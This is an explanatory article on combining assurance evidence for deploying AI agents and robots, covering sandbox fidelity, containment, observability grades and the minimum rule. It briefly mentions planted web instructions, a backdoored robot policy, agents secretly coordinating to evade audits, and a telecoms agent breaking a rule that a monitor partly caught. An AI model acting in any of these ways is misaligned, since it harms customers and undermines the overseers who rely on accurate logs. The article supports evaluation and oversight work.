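# The weakest-link rule for combining assurance evidence into a deployment claim

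## What an assurance argument has to show before deployment

The weakest-link rule, or minimum rule, limits what reviewers can conclude from a set of tests about an AI system in real use. Organisations usually test such a system somewhere safer than the place where it will work, and the tests tend to be good in some respects and poor in others. Under the rule, a reviewer grades each respect separately, and a conclusion can be no stronger than the lowest grade among the respects it depends on. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) states the rule for test environments. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies a similar rule to audits of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and use software tools with little supervision.

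### An agent that did well on copied websites

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to handle orders, returns and email for its customers. Its engineers build a sandbox, a bounded, instrumented environment for testing an AI system before or during limited use. They set it up with fictitious accounts and copies of the websites. The agent completes most of the several hundred tasks it attempts there. A manager concludes from the success rate that the agent can now be given real accounts.

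The success rate directly shows only that the agent completed those tasks on those copies. The manager's conclusion needs more support. The logs have to show what the agent did during each successful task, because an agent can place an order correctly and also open a file it shouldn't have. The copies have to behave like the real sites wherever a difference would change what the agent does. The tasks have to include difficult cases, such as pages where an attacker has planted instructions. When the agent makes a mistake with a real account, something has to limit the damage, such as a permission gate that stops large payments. There also has to be some reason to think that results from the copies hold on the real sites, and getting the same results twice on the copies doesn't provide one.

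If the engineers kept full logs, the test covered the first of these steps and may have covered part of the third. It did not cover the permission gate. A fictitious account holds no money, so the several hundred runs could not show whether a limit on real spending works.

Sandbox builders often have good reasons for what they leave out. *WebArena* (2023), a widely used set of self-hosted websites for testing agents, uses data from real sites but avoids live ones, because CAPTCHAs (checks that keep automated visitors out), changing content and altered settings would make it hard to compare systems fairly over time. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes things that an agent with a real account will meet on its first day. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, list three simplifications common in such environments: the network and servers never fail, nobody attacks the agent,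 and the pages never change. When they added network and server faults through a proxy, success rates fell significantly. Their main experiments used GPT-4o, which is several generations old, so the size of the drop is of historical interest, but the list of omissions still describes many sandboxes.

More recently, *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs, across 144 live web platforms. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, far below the same models' scores on established benchmarks such as WebArena. The tasks differ from WebArena's as well as the sites, so the gap reflects both harder work and a more realistic setting, and both models have since had successors. An agent can also fail a task without causing harm, for example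 by giving up at a CAPTCHA. Still, the comparison shows that a model's score in one environment can be a poor guide to its score in another.

Even this test doesn't answer the manager's hardest question, because it leaves out tasks where an error with a real account would do the most harm. To keep the agents from placing real orders, Zhang and colleagues intercept the last request of each task before it reaches the website's server. They checked the interception on human runs of all 153 tasks, and it worked every time. But they excluded tasks they could not make safe this way, including real payments with no safe point of interception and chains of irreversible steps.

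### Assurance cases

Engineers in older hazardous industries typically set out an inference like the manager's as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to subclaims, assumptions and evidence. When the claim concerns safety, the argument is usually called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024), interest grew considerably after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The public inquiry into that disaster asked for safety assessments in the form of a safety case, updated at regular intervals and after any major change of circumstances.

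AI developers took up the idea much later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written them into their safety frameworks.

McGeorge and Glomsrud, who work at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, use the international standard ISO/IEC 15026 to define the parts of a reasoning step in an assurance case. A step leads from premises to a conclusion within a stated context, which covers the system, its surroundings and its intended use. The step also needs a justification, which is a reason to think that these premises support this conclusion in these circumstances. Confidence in the conclusion depends on confidence in the justification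 and in every premise. The manager's argument has one premise (the success rate) and no justification, and its context changed between the premise and the conclusion.

The standard would require the manager to document more, but not to test better. *Systems and software engineering*, the ISO/IEC part that covers assurance cases, requires a top-level claim, systematic argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions, but sets no requirements for their quality. An assurance case can therefore contain all four and still rest on a test that never examined the point in dispute. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", meaning that the document merely confirms a decision already made.

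Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI developers' safety cases rely too heavily on tests of a finished system. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and pre-release tests are one step among many. If they are right, even excellent sandbox evidence is only part of the case for deployment. Rules for combining test evidence can improve that part but cannot replace the rest.

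### Local claims, deployment claims and what bounds them

Much of the manager's error comes from treating two claims as one. A deployment claim, which Singh and colleagues write as D, is the conclusion about the system in real use that someone wants the evidence to support. In this case, D is that the agent can safely operate customers' real accounts. A local claim is a narrower conclusion that covers only the conditions tested. Here, it is that this version of the agent completed these tasks, on these copies, with the permissions it had there. The mistake is only in treating the local claim as D. The local claim may be very well supported, and it is useful in itself, for example to an engineer choosing between two versions of the agent.

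A claim is bounded when it specifies the version of the system, the test conditions, the assumptions behind the inference and the remaining uncertainty. For an agent, the version includes more than the model number. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) identify a deployment by at least its model, software harness, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner and the time that configuration was in force. They note that an agent with read-only credentials in a sandbox poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials. On that view, the system the manager proposes to deploy is not the one that was tested, even though the model is unchanged.

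In a working draft circulated for comment, Hsu and colleagues propose that each institution claim that its agent works reliably at a defined level of autonomy, within a defined domain, for defined classes of action and under defined controls. Defining each part makes it possible to check each part. For example, the claim about autonomy fails if the approval logs show people approving requests by reflex, and the claim about controls fails if a documented control is missing from the running configuration. The claim would also have an end date, and a material change such as a new tool or wider credentials can void it sooner. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, sets similar limits on its claims and adds one for the machine's physical body.

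Researchers disagree about how far evidence from one bounded setting can be applied to another. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger of evidence that allows no transfer between deployments. Taken strictly, this rule would give the agent with real accounts no credit for its sandbox results. Singh and colleagues allow sandbox results to count towards D, provided that someone states and defends the assumptions behind the transfer.

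The proposed form for a claim has two sentences. The first is that, in a given sandbox and under stated assumptions, means of intervention and methods of measurement, system U has property P over the scenarios that the testers executed, with a stated uncertainty. The second is that these observations support deployment claim D only as far as the assumptions justify. Separating P from D prevents readers from mistaking a measured result for a prediction. The form also distinguishes the scenarios that the testers executed from those that the sandbox could have run. For example, a sandbox's ability to simulate a hijacked web page provides no evidence if the testers never switched the page on.

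Singh and colleagues sort the assumptions into six kinds. The examples here apply them to the company's agent.

- Fidelity assumptions state which features of the real setting the sandbox reproduces. A copied checkout page might need to time out and reject bad addresses as the real one does.
- Coverage assumptions mark out the events and the attacker positions that the tests included. A campaign with no hostile email in it says nothing about hostile email.
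- Observability assumptions identify what the monitors could not see, such as whether the agent read a private message that it had no need to read.
- Containment assumptions set bounds on the harm that was possible while the test ran. With fictitious accounts the bound is low, provided that the sandbox has no working connection to the company's live systems.
- Transfer assumptions give the reason for extending results from the executed scenarios to the target setting. A comparison of the same tasks on the copies and on the real sites would be one such reason.
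- Governance assumptions settle who may review the records and how the records enter the decision to deploy.

A false assumption can invalidate the conclusion whether or not anyone wrote it down. Writing it down lets engineers check it against later evidence. If the agent sends a payment that never appears in the logs, the observability assumption was false, and the engineers know they have to repair the logging before they argue about anything else.

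### From assumptions to a question about grades

Each assumption either holds or fails, but the evidence for it can be strong or weak in several respects, called dimensions. Singh and colleagues use fifteen, but three are enough to follow the main argument. Fidelity is how closely the test environment matches the real one in the ways that matter to the claim. Containment is how well the set-up limits the harm the system could do. Observability is how fully the records capture what happened, including whatever a reviewer would need to explain a failure. Although these names overlap with those of the assumptions, a dimension is a basis for judging evidence rather than a condition that must be true.

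The reviewer expresses the judgement as a grade of Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. These grades give only an order. Strong is better than Moderate, but the scale doesn't specify by how much, or whether the step from Weak to Moderate is the same size. Each grade also applies to a particular claim. The logs that suffice for the local claim about completed tasks may not be enough for a claim about customers' privacy.

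A good grade on one dimension does not guarantee good grades on the others, and sometimes improving one lowers another. WebArena's copies make a test easy to repeat but somewhat less realistic. Zhang and colleagues make their test more realistic by using live sites, but these can change between runs. Most test campaigns will therefore end with mixed grades, as with the company's agent, where the logs are good, the copies are passable, and nobody has any evidence about limits on real accounts.

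Someone still has to decide how strong a deployment claim that list permits. One option is to take the minimum, the lowest grade among the dimensions the claim needs. Another is to convert the grades to numbers and average them, perhaps weighting some dimensions more heavily, so that good logs partly make up for a poor copy. A third is to put each grade on a scale from zero to one and multiply, so that every shortfall lowers the result. A fourth is to give the decision-maker the whole list without combining the grades. Earlier work on the credibility of simulations kept its assessments separate, and Singh and colleagues also keep the list, alongside the minimum.

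## Grading the evidence on each dimension

However a reviewer combines the grades, someone has to assign them first. Singh and colleagues sort their fifteen dimensions into three groups.

- Core properties of the evidence: sensing and world fidelity (how closely what the system perceives in the test matches the real setting), controllability (how freely testers can vary the scenarios), observability, containment, and reproducibility (whether someone else can rerun the test).
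- Realism and integration, mostly for physical systems: timing, network realism, the response of actuators and plant (motors and the machinery or vehicle they move), the inclusion of production hardware and software, the injection of attacks and faults, the portability of scenarios between tools, and sim-to-real transfer, meaning evidence that results in the sandbox correspond to results in the field.
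- Scale, openness and accountability: scalability (whether testers can run enough experiments for the claim), openness to audit, and governance records such as approvals and risk registers.

The list is aimed mainly at robots, vehicles and industrial equipment, so some entries in the middle group matter little to a shopping agent. All fifteen entries describe the test and its records, not how well the system performed. If the company's agent failed every task in a well-instrumented sandbox, the engineers would have strong evidence that it fails.

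### Fidelity, containment and observability

For a robot or a car, a reviewer grades fidelity by comparing sandbox readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) with calibrated readings from a laboratory or the field. The comparison also covers lighting, weather and the behaviour of nearby people and vehicles. For this, the reviewer needs the sensor models, the remaining calibration errors, the origin of each scene and a stated range of uncertainty. Fidelity typically fails when a scene looks right to a person but the sensor readings are wrong, or when simulated pedestrians don't behave like real ones. For a web agent, the nearest equivalent would be to compare the copied pages, error messages and incoming emails with real ones.

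In the first version of their paper, Singh and colleagues used one general fidelity dimension. They warned that visual realism does not imply realistic contact between objects, but reviewers still had to grade both under the same heading. The current version narrows the dimension to sensing and world fidelity. It explicitly excludes timing, network transport and the response of actuators and plant, which have their own dimensions.

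Grading each channel separately matters because a good result in one can otherwise hide a bad result in another. For example, engineers training a robot arm in simulation to handle glassware may have carefully checked the simulated camera images against real ones. That check does not show whether the simulated gripper presses as hard or slips as often as the real one, because the simulator computes images and contact forces separately. Timing can also fail on its own, as when an accurate image reaches the controller too late to be useful.

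If a reviewer gave images, forces and timing a single grade, good camera data could make that grade respectable even if the force data were poor. Applying the minimum rule would then not reveal the poor force data, because the reviewer would already have averaged them with the other data in that dimension.

Containment covers limits on harm to people, computer systems, equipment, data and operations. The reviewer examines network isolation, access controls, the scope of any credentials and the means of stopping the system. Relevant records include network diagrams, firewall rules, access logs and tests of interlocks, which are devices that block a dangerous action. A common failure is a forgotten connection between the testbed and live operations, which can let a fault spread or an intruder move between them.

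Singh and colleagues want a record that the control was active during the run in question, not just a diagram of the intended boundary. For an emergency stop, the record would include the triggering event, the time the relay took and the final state of the machine under load. They would also keep records of failed controls, since these can show which assumption was wrong.

To grade observability, a reviewer checks the logs for gaps and compares their contents with the variables in the claim. The records include system traces, the true state of the environment, human interventions and a description of the log format. When the logs omit the variable that would explain an outcome, engineers may blame a failure on the wrong cause or misread a success. Suppose a robot heads for a shelf and stops just in time. Unless the logs show its commands, its position and the operator's actions on the same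 timeline, nobody can tell whether the robot corrected itself, the operator stopped it or the test equipment masked the fault.

A record can also be authentic and still cover less than it appears to. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe how a provider of verification infrastructure measured a register of 3,413 public addresses. The provider had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of their content. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the instrument's limit. A digital fingerprint of a truncated page can be correct and tamper-proof, but it is evidence only about the part the instrument read. The provider also found 298 pages whose fingerprint had changed between visits, and 294 of these had the same length as before, so a check on length alone would have missed nearly all the changes.

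Ghanem and Al-Bander attach three statements to each record that a conclusion depends on: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the observer excluded and why. They report these alongside their evidence integrity grade but don't factor them into it. In Singh and colleagues' scheme, gaps in the logs directly lower the observability grade.

### What each grade requires

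Singh and colleagues grade in words because they think the evidence is rarely precise enough to support a number. Besides the four ordered grades, they allow Unclear when the reviewer has too little information. The table below lists their criteria, and the right-hand column shows how they apply to a spending limit for the company's agent.

| Grade | What the evidence must show | Example: a limit on the agent's payments |
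|---|---|---|
| Strong | Documented measurements for this dimension and this claim, with records that others can review | Engineers tried to exceed the limit in the production configuration and kept logs of every refusal |
| Moderate | A documented and plausible capability, with incomplete validation, calibration, replication or records | The design documents describe the limit, but nobody has tried to exceed it |
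| Weak | Partial or indirect support, reliance on undocumented defaults, or a poor match with the main conditions or threats in deployment | The engineers rely on the payment provider's default limit, which they have not documented |
| Absent | The capability or record that the claim needs is not there | The agent can spend any amount |
| Unclear | Public evidence is insufficient | The supplier mentions a limit but has released no details |

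A reviewer who marks a dimension Unclear is not supposed to raise the grade because the developer has a good reputation, or lower it because the developer is silent. But a deployment decision can't wait indefinitely for the missing information, so Singh and colleagues count Unclear as Absent when they work out what the evidence permits. They reasoned in the first version of their paper that evidence nobody has read supports a conclusion no better than evidence that does not exist. Ghanem and Al-Bander take the same approach to records of unknown scope, which in their protocol cannot support a conclusion about anything beyond what the observer saw.

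Counting Unclear as Absent also removes an incentive to hide poor results. If Unclear counted as Moderate, for example, a supplier with a poor test result would do better to withhold it than to publish it. Counting Unclear as Absent is hard on a supplier whose records are good but confidential, although that supplier can improve the grade by showing them to the reviewer. It still makes sense to keep the word Unclear in the written evidence profile, because the two grades have different remedies. The company may only need to ask its supplier for a document, whereas its engineers would have to build a missing spending limit.

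### Different claims from the same tests

Each grade applies to a particular claim, so one test campaign can earn very different grades on the same dimension. The clearest example is containment in the company's runs on fictitious accounts. If the engineers tested the separation between the sandbox and the live systems, containment is Strong for the claim that the testing itself could not have cost any customer money, since the accounts held none. Containment is Absent for the manager's claim that the agent can safely operate real accounts, because with fictitious accounts no run was subject to a limit on real spending.

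Singh and colleagues reach a similar result for an agent tested in WebArena or a comparable environment. They grade the evidence for observability and reproducibility as Strong, and the evidence of containment for real accounts as Absent.

Some dimensions don't apply to a narrow claim. A claim about performance on the copied websites doesn't cover the real ones, so it needs no evidence of transfer. A reviewer should mark transfer as inapplicable for that claim, and reserve Absent for evidence that a claim needs but lacks.

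However, Singh and colleagues are not entirely consistent about containment. They also grade space-mission simulators as evidence for a claim about the assurance of real missions, and rate them Strong for containment because a simulated rehearsal has no real-world consequences. By their reasoning about the web agent, this should count for little towards a claim about a real mission. Their definition of containment seems to cover both limits on harm during the test and evidence that limits will hold in use. Two careful reviewers could therefore give grades at opposite ends of the scale, so an evidence profile should specify which meaning it uses.

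### A comparison of sandbox families

Singh and colleagues apply the criteria to eleven families of sandboxes, grading each family against a deployment claim typical of its field. Five of the families show the range of results.

| Family | Deployment claim | Strong dimensions include | Weak or Absent dimensions include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving simulators, such as CARLA | Road safety within a declared operating domain | Controllability, scenario portability | Timing, network realism and transfer (Weak) |
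| Large-scale simulators for robot learning | Safety of learned robot policies | Controllability, reproducibility, scalability | Network realism (Absent); timing, actuator realism and transfer (Weak) |
| Security ranges for industrial control systems | Physical resilience under cyberattack | Observability, containment, network realism, attack injection | Transfer and scalability (Weak) |
| Benchmarks for AI on small devices | Safety of the whole system | Reproducibility, timing | Containment, network realism, actuator realism and transfer (Absent) |
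| Regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises a trial | Technical safety in deployment | Governance | Nine technical dimensions (Absent) |

No family is best on every dimension, and none of the eleven reaches Strong on sensing and world fidelity, actuator and plant realism, or sim-to-real transfer. To earn a high grade on any of these three, engineers need to compare measurements from the sandbox with measurements from the real setting. They can achieve reproducibility or controllability within the sandbox, which is probably cheaper and may explain much of the pattern.

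The low grades show how far a family falls short of its deployment claim, but they don't rule out narrower uses. For example, a benchmark for small devices can measure a chip's response time very well even though it doesn't test whether a machine containing the chip is safe. The grades describe families in general, so a particular driving campaign with matched measurements from the road could earn better ones. The comparison also has no row for web agents, so the company could not take a profile from it.

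### Agreement between reviewers

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo assigned all these grades themselves. They publish the criteria, the reference claims and a rationale for each family, so readers can dispute particular grades. But they report no measure of agreement between graders, and they noted in the first version of the paper that the grading was not done by an independent panel, so it is hard to know how many grades would change if other people assigned them.

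Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, point out that assessors who work from checklists and narrative accounts may interpret the same evidence differently. In their method, assessors score the security controls of an AI project from 0 to 3 on evidence such as dependency lists and scan reports. A written rubric guides each score, and a fixed computation turns the scores into risk levels. The same scores always produce the same risk levels, but two assessors could still score the same evidence differently. Studies of agreement on other graded scales give a rough idea of how much reviewers differ, and their results vary widely.

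Medicine has a longer history of grading evidence. The review *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* used GRADE, a standard scale for rating the certainty of a body of medical evidence. The reviewers measured agreement between pairs of reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.5 to 1.00, with an average of 0.75.

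Agreement between raters varies widely across studies. At the low end, two experts in *MedSkillAudit* (2026) ranked 75 "skills", which are packaged capabilities for medical research agents. They chose the same rank for 28 skills (37.3%) and came within one rank for 56, and kappa was only 0.270. At the high end, eight raters in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, reproduced one rater's severity bands in 111 of 120 ratings.

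The experts in *MedSkillAudit* did not calibrate their judgement on shared examples first. The raters in *Beyond the Mandate* practised on two examples, then answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers derived the severity band from the answers. This suggests that practice and narrower questions help, but the studies also differ in subject and scale, so the comparison can't isolate either effect. A reviewer of the company's logs could likewise list each variable in the claim and check whether the logs contain it before grading observability. Preventing even single-step disagreements is worth the effort, because under the minimum rule one mistaken low grade can decide the result.

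### Typed evidence records

Reviewers who agree on every grade could still disagree about what kind of conclusion the evidence supports, so *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* gives each piece of evidence a type. An exact result holds for every run of a deployment under stated assumptions. A suite result counts what happened on a named set of tests. A risk bound puts an upper or lower limit on the probability of a violation for a specified distribution of runs. A descriptive result only summarises observations, such as the share of failures that a monitor caught.

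Each record also identifies the deployment, the requirement, the information available to the checker, the assumptions and the origin of the data. The requirement has an acceptance contract that fixes in advance what type of evidence would satisfy it. Under these contracts, no descriptive statistic, however good, can meet a requirement for an exact result.

The paper tries this on 456 recorded runs of a telecoms support agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so its error rates are of little interest now, but the reasoning does not depend on them. One rule forbids the agent to restore a phone line after the records show that the contract has ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes because it checked only the outcome.

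A monitor trained to warn of this breach caught 22 of the 30 breaches and raised 42 false alarms. Even if it had caught all 30 with no false alarms, that would only describe its performance on recorded runs and could not establish that a deployed agent never restores such a line. A gate that refuses the request before it takes effect can establish this if every restoration request passes through the gate and the gate has the contract record the agent saw. The exact result then applies only to the system with the gate, and the original system still does not meet the requirement.

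A spotless test record is not an exact result either. Another rule allows at most one tool call per message, and the agent kept to it in all 456 runs. This satisfies a contract for a suite result, but the true violation rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The 456 runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks, so it is safer to treat the tasks as the independent trials, which gives a bound of about 2.6%. Counting every run separately would give about 0.7%, which is too optimistic. Both bounds also assume that future work resembles the test tasks, which a corpus of released runs does not establish.

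On the four-grade scale, a reviewer might well grade the logs and the repeatability of these 456 runs as Strong, and a hurried reader could take "Strong" to mean that the agent never breaks the rule. Recording the type of each result would prevent that misreading. Types can't replace grades, though, because they apply only to requirements that are written down precisely, and nobody has a formula for whether a copied shop resembles the real one. A reviewer could sensibly use both by noting the type of each result beside the grade it supports.

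Even evidence of the right type is only as useful as the requirement it addresses. One of the telecoms rules requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling a top-up, and the agent followed it in all 181 runs where it applied. In one of those runs, the agent found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told them that plenty was left, and still sold them a two-dollar top-up.

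## Deciding which dimensions are necessary

The minimum rule applies only to the dimensions that a claim D needs, which Singh and colleagues write as Rel(D). The lowest grade among these dimensions sets the cap, which is the highest strength the rule allows for the claim. Someone has to choose the dimensions, and their choices affect the cap as much as the grades do.

Suppose the company's tests, as evidence for the manager's claim about real accounts, earn Strong for observability and reproducibility, Moderate for fidelity, Weak for attack injection and for transfer to the real sites, and Absent for containment. If the reviewer lists all six dimensions as necessary, the cap is Absent. Leaving out containment raises it to Weak, and leaving out attack injection and transfer as well raises it to Moderate. If the list has only observability and reproducibility, the cap is Strong. A reviewer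 could therefore reach any result on the scale by choosing the list, without changing any of the grades.

Adding a dimension can only lower the cap or leave it unchanged, so a company that wants a higher cap has a reason to argue for fewer dimensions.

### The test for inclusion

A dimension belongs in Rel(D) if its failure alone would invalidate the argument for D. To test this, a reviewer can imagine that the dimension is Absent and every other one is Strong, and ask whether the argument still holds. Containment is necessary for the manager's claim, because without a limit one mistaken payment could cost any amount, however good the logs are. Scenario portability is unnecessary. It would be inconvenient if the engineers couldn't move their test tasks to another sandbox, but this wouldn't affect whether the agent is safe with customers' accounts.

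Singh and colleagues want reviewers to derive the list of necessary dimensions from the hazards and threats that the claim has to address, within the limits that applicable standards set. A hazard analysis starts from a possible harm and works back to its causes. In one of their examples, a robot policy passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot. The simulated gripper may have been more forgiving than the real one, or the simulation's clock may have been hiding delays. Actuator realism and timing therefore belong on the list.

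Neither would reveal that someone had poisoned the policy to misbehave when a particular object comes into view. A threat model covers that possibility by setting out who might attack the system, what access they have and which route they would take. Here it adds attack injection.

Standards can add dimensions that engineers overlook. Engineers who consider only accidents might list sensing, tyre contact and timing for a claim about automatic braking. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, adds threat analysis, attack and fault injection, and security validation over the vehicle's life. In Singh and colleagues' mapping, the standard supports three further dimensions: attack injection, containment and network realism.

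IEC 62443 serves a similar purpose for industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with common security needs, and conduits, which are the communication paths between them. A claim that a water plant's controller can withstand an attack needs evidence that testing represented the relevant zones, conduits and attacker positions. Without a model of these, even a successful isolation test can leave the argument incomplete.

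These mappings are interpretations by Singh and colleagues, who advise checking the individual clauses for each system. Engineers using IEC 62443 also have to work out the threats to learned components in each application. Neither standard is written for a shopping agent. Where no standard settles the question, Singh and colleagues ask for the remaining judgement to appear in the threat model, with reasons specific to the claim.

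The fifteen dimensions may be incomplete. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends subclaims about model behaviour, physical limits, fault containment, cybersecurity, recovery, human interaction and monitoring. Human interaction has no dimension of its own among the fifteen, although Singh and colleagues note that operators can mask failures or become part of a safeguard that nobody has modelled. If the company's staff will approve the agent's larger orders, the claim depends on whether they read the requests. Because only listed dimensions can lower the cap, a reviewer should add one for this.

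### Errors of omission and inclusion

Leaving out a necessary dimension inflates the cap. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a numerical model of audits to show that this error can be large. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard the evidence is to alter.

An auditor appointed by a regulator may use different technology from the audited agent but rely on the provider's ordinary logs. This audit gets a 3 for appointment, a 3 for technology and a 1 for evidence. If the rubric had no dimension for evidence, the audit would earn the top grade. Yet in the model, the auditor reports 85.9% of one kind of fault and 100% of another, but none of the faults in which an operator rewrites the log or two agents secretly coordinate, because ordinary logs give it no reliable trace of either.

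Worst-case detection is the chance of reporting a fault of the kind that the auditor is least likely to find. In an audit with top grades, lowering any one of the three grades to zero reduces this chance by 76.0 to 85.9 percentage points. A rubric without the affected dimension would not show the loss. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the model's parameters rather than measuring them, so the percentages are illustrative. The zeros for the audit with ordinary logs depend only on their assumption about which faults leave usable records.

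The threat model can change the result just as sharply. Under the original four kinds of fault, 24 of the 64 possible combinations of grades give worst-case detection above zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander then add a fifth kind, in which the provider fabricates records before committing them to a tamper-evident log, and only 12 combinations still do. For an audit with a grade of 2 on all three dimensions, which they suggest as a provisional minimum for high-risk systems, worst-case detection falls from 45.8% to zero, even though the audit itself is unchanged.

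Including an irrelevant dimension can block a sound claim. The robot-learning simulators that Singh and colleagues graded contain no network model. This matters for a warehouse robot that receives commands by radio, but not for an arm with its controller on board and no network connection. Suppose the engineers test that arm on real hardware and earn Moderate on every dimension the claim needs. If a reviewer leaves network realism on the list, the rule still caps the claim at Absent, and the engineers could raise the cap only by modelling a network that the arm does not have.

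A reviewer who listed all fifteen dimensions every time, to be safe, would learn very little about any particular claim. On Singh and colleagues' published grades, this would cap four of their eleven sandbox families at Absent and the other seven at Weak.

Leaving out a necessary dimension is usually more dangerous than including an unnecessary one, because it can put an unsafe system into use, whereas an unnecessary dimension mostly takes extra time and money. It therefore seems reasonable to keep a doubtful dimension on the list until someone explains why the argument would still hold if that dimension failed. Writing the list before anyone knows the grades also helps, because nobody can then tell which entry will be inconvenient. Singh and colleagues recommend a preregistered protocol and a review of the claim's scope for similar reasons.

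### Narrowing the claim

If the cap is too low for the decision, one option is to claim less. The table uses the company's grades from above to show how claiming less shortens the list of necessary dimensions.

| Claim about the company's agent | Necessary dimensions | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| It completed these tasks on the copied sites in the recorded runs | Observability | Strong |
| It will get similar results if someone reruns the tasks on the copies | Observability, reproducibility | Strong |
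| It can complete similar tasks on the real sites | The two above, plus fidelity and transfer | Weak |
| It can safely operate customers' real accounts | The four above, plus attack injection and containment | Absent |

Transfer is unnecessary for the two claims about the copies, and containment of real spending is unnecessary for the first three claims because they are not about safety. Observability is necessary for every claim, since even a plain report of what happened requires complete records. Narrowing a claim does not change the grades of the remaining dimensions. If reproducibility were only Moderate, the second claim could be graded no higher than Moderate, however modest its wording.

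The lists in the table are nearly the same as those that produced a misleading cap at the start of this section, but now the claim changes with the list. Singh and colleagues allow a dimension to be dropped when the local claim "genuinely makes no assertion" about it, but not merely because its grade is inconvenient. A reviewer can check this by comparing the old and new claims and finding the words that depended on the missing dimension. If they are still in the new claim, someone has removed a grade without narrowing the claim.

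If the company narrows its claim, it must also narrow its decision, for example to starting a longer trial with fictitious money. If it reports the first claim but gives the agent real accounts anyway, it is still relying on the fourth claim.

Some dimensions are easy to drop by mistake. Suppose the company narrows its claim to an agent that can read customers' orders but cannot buy anything. The limit on spending is no longer necessary, but attack injection and containment of customer data still are, because a planted instruction could make the agent reveal someone's address.

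### Adding a safeguard

Engineers can also change the system by putting a simpler, verified mechanism around a learned policy, either a runtime monitor that takes over when the system approaches a limit or a hardware interlock that cuts the power. This changes the claim too. The original claim about a robot arm might be that its policy will never press dangerously hard on a person. With a force sensor in the wrist and a relay that cuts the motors, the claim becomes that the arm will stop before it causes injury, whatever the policy does.

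For such a guarded claim, Singh and colleagues centre the necessary dimensions on the safeguard:

- The monitor's validity. The force limit has to be low enough to prevent injury, and the sensor has to measure force accurately.
- Timing. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels five centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a slow relay could make a correct limit useless.
- Containment. The safeguard has to cover the ways in which the arm could do harm. A wrist sensor may not notice that the elbow is pressing on someone.
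- Authority to stop the system. The relay has to cut the power even while the policy is commanding movement, and the software must not be able to restore it unnoticed.

The list of fifteen dimensions does not include validity or authority, so a reviewer has to grade them through other dimensions. Validity requires observable state and validated sensing for the monitor, and authority requires tests of the intervention and of the machine's physical response to it.

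If the safeguard works independently of the policy's cameras, the realism of the simulated camera images is no longer necessary for this claim, and a Weak grade there stops setting the cap. The cap may not rise, though, because an untested interlock could easily become the new bottleneck, the necessary dimension with the lowest grade. Singh and colleagues want engineers to provoke violations deliberately. They also want tests for unnecessary stops, which matter because people may disable a safeguard that keeps interrupting their work.

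If the monitor and the policy share a sensor, that sensor's fidelity becomes a necessary dimension again. Suppose the arm's monitor detects hands through the same depth camera that guides the policy. If glare or a deliberate attack makes a hand disappear from the image, the policy moves the arm into what looks like empty space, and the monitor doesn't stop it because it can't detect the hand either.

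A shared stop path can cause the same problem even when the sensors work. Singh and colleagues give the example of a software stop command that waits in the same blocked message queue as the commands it is supposed to override. They recommend testing with stale commands and delayed execution, and using physical interlocks that limit the machine's energy independently of the learned controller.

The company's agent could have a similar weakness. A payment gate that reads the amount from the payment request can catch an order that is too large, even if the agent misread the price. If the gate relies on the agent's summary of the order, a misleading web page can cause both to fail. Even a good gate supports only a claim about spending, so the company would need other evidence about privacy.

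### When either of two arguments would be enough

The inclusion test assumes that every support is needed. *Position* (2026), a paper on combining evaluation scores, states this condition as serial dependence and gives the example that a text must be factual before its fluency matters. Some safety arguments don't meet this condition. Suppose the company wants to claim that the agent cannot spend more than $200 of a customer's money. Either a payment gate in the company's software or a prepaid card that never holds more than $200 would be enough to support the claim.

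Suppose the evidence for the gate is Weak, because it depends on undocumented settings, and the evidence for the card is Strong, because the engineers repeatedly tried to overspend and the bank refused every time. Taking the minimum of the two gives Weak, but the cap would have been Strong if the company had used only the card. Adding a second safeguard would therefore lower the rating, even if that safeguard could do no harm.

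Applying the inclusion test literally creates the opposite problem. The claim would survive the failure of either the gate or the card alone, so the test excludes both from Rel(D). The cap would then not reflect spending limits and could remain high even if neither safeguard worked.

Singh and colleagues define their rule for serial arguments and don't provide for this case. A simple repair is to treat "at least one of these limits works" as a single necessary support and give it the better of the two grades:

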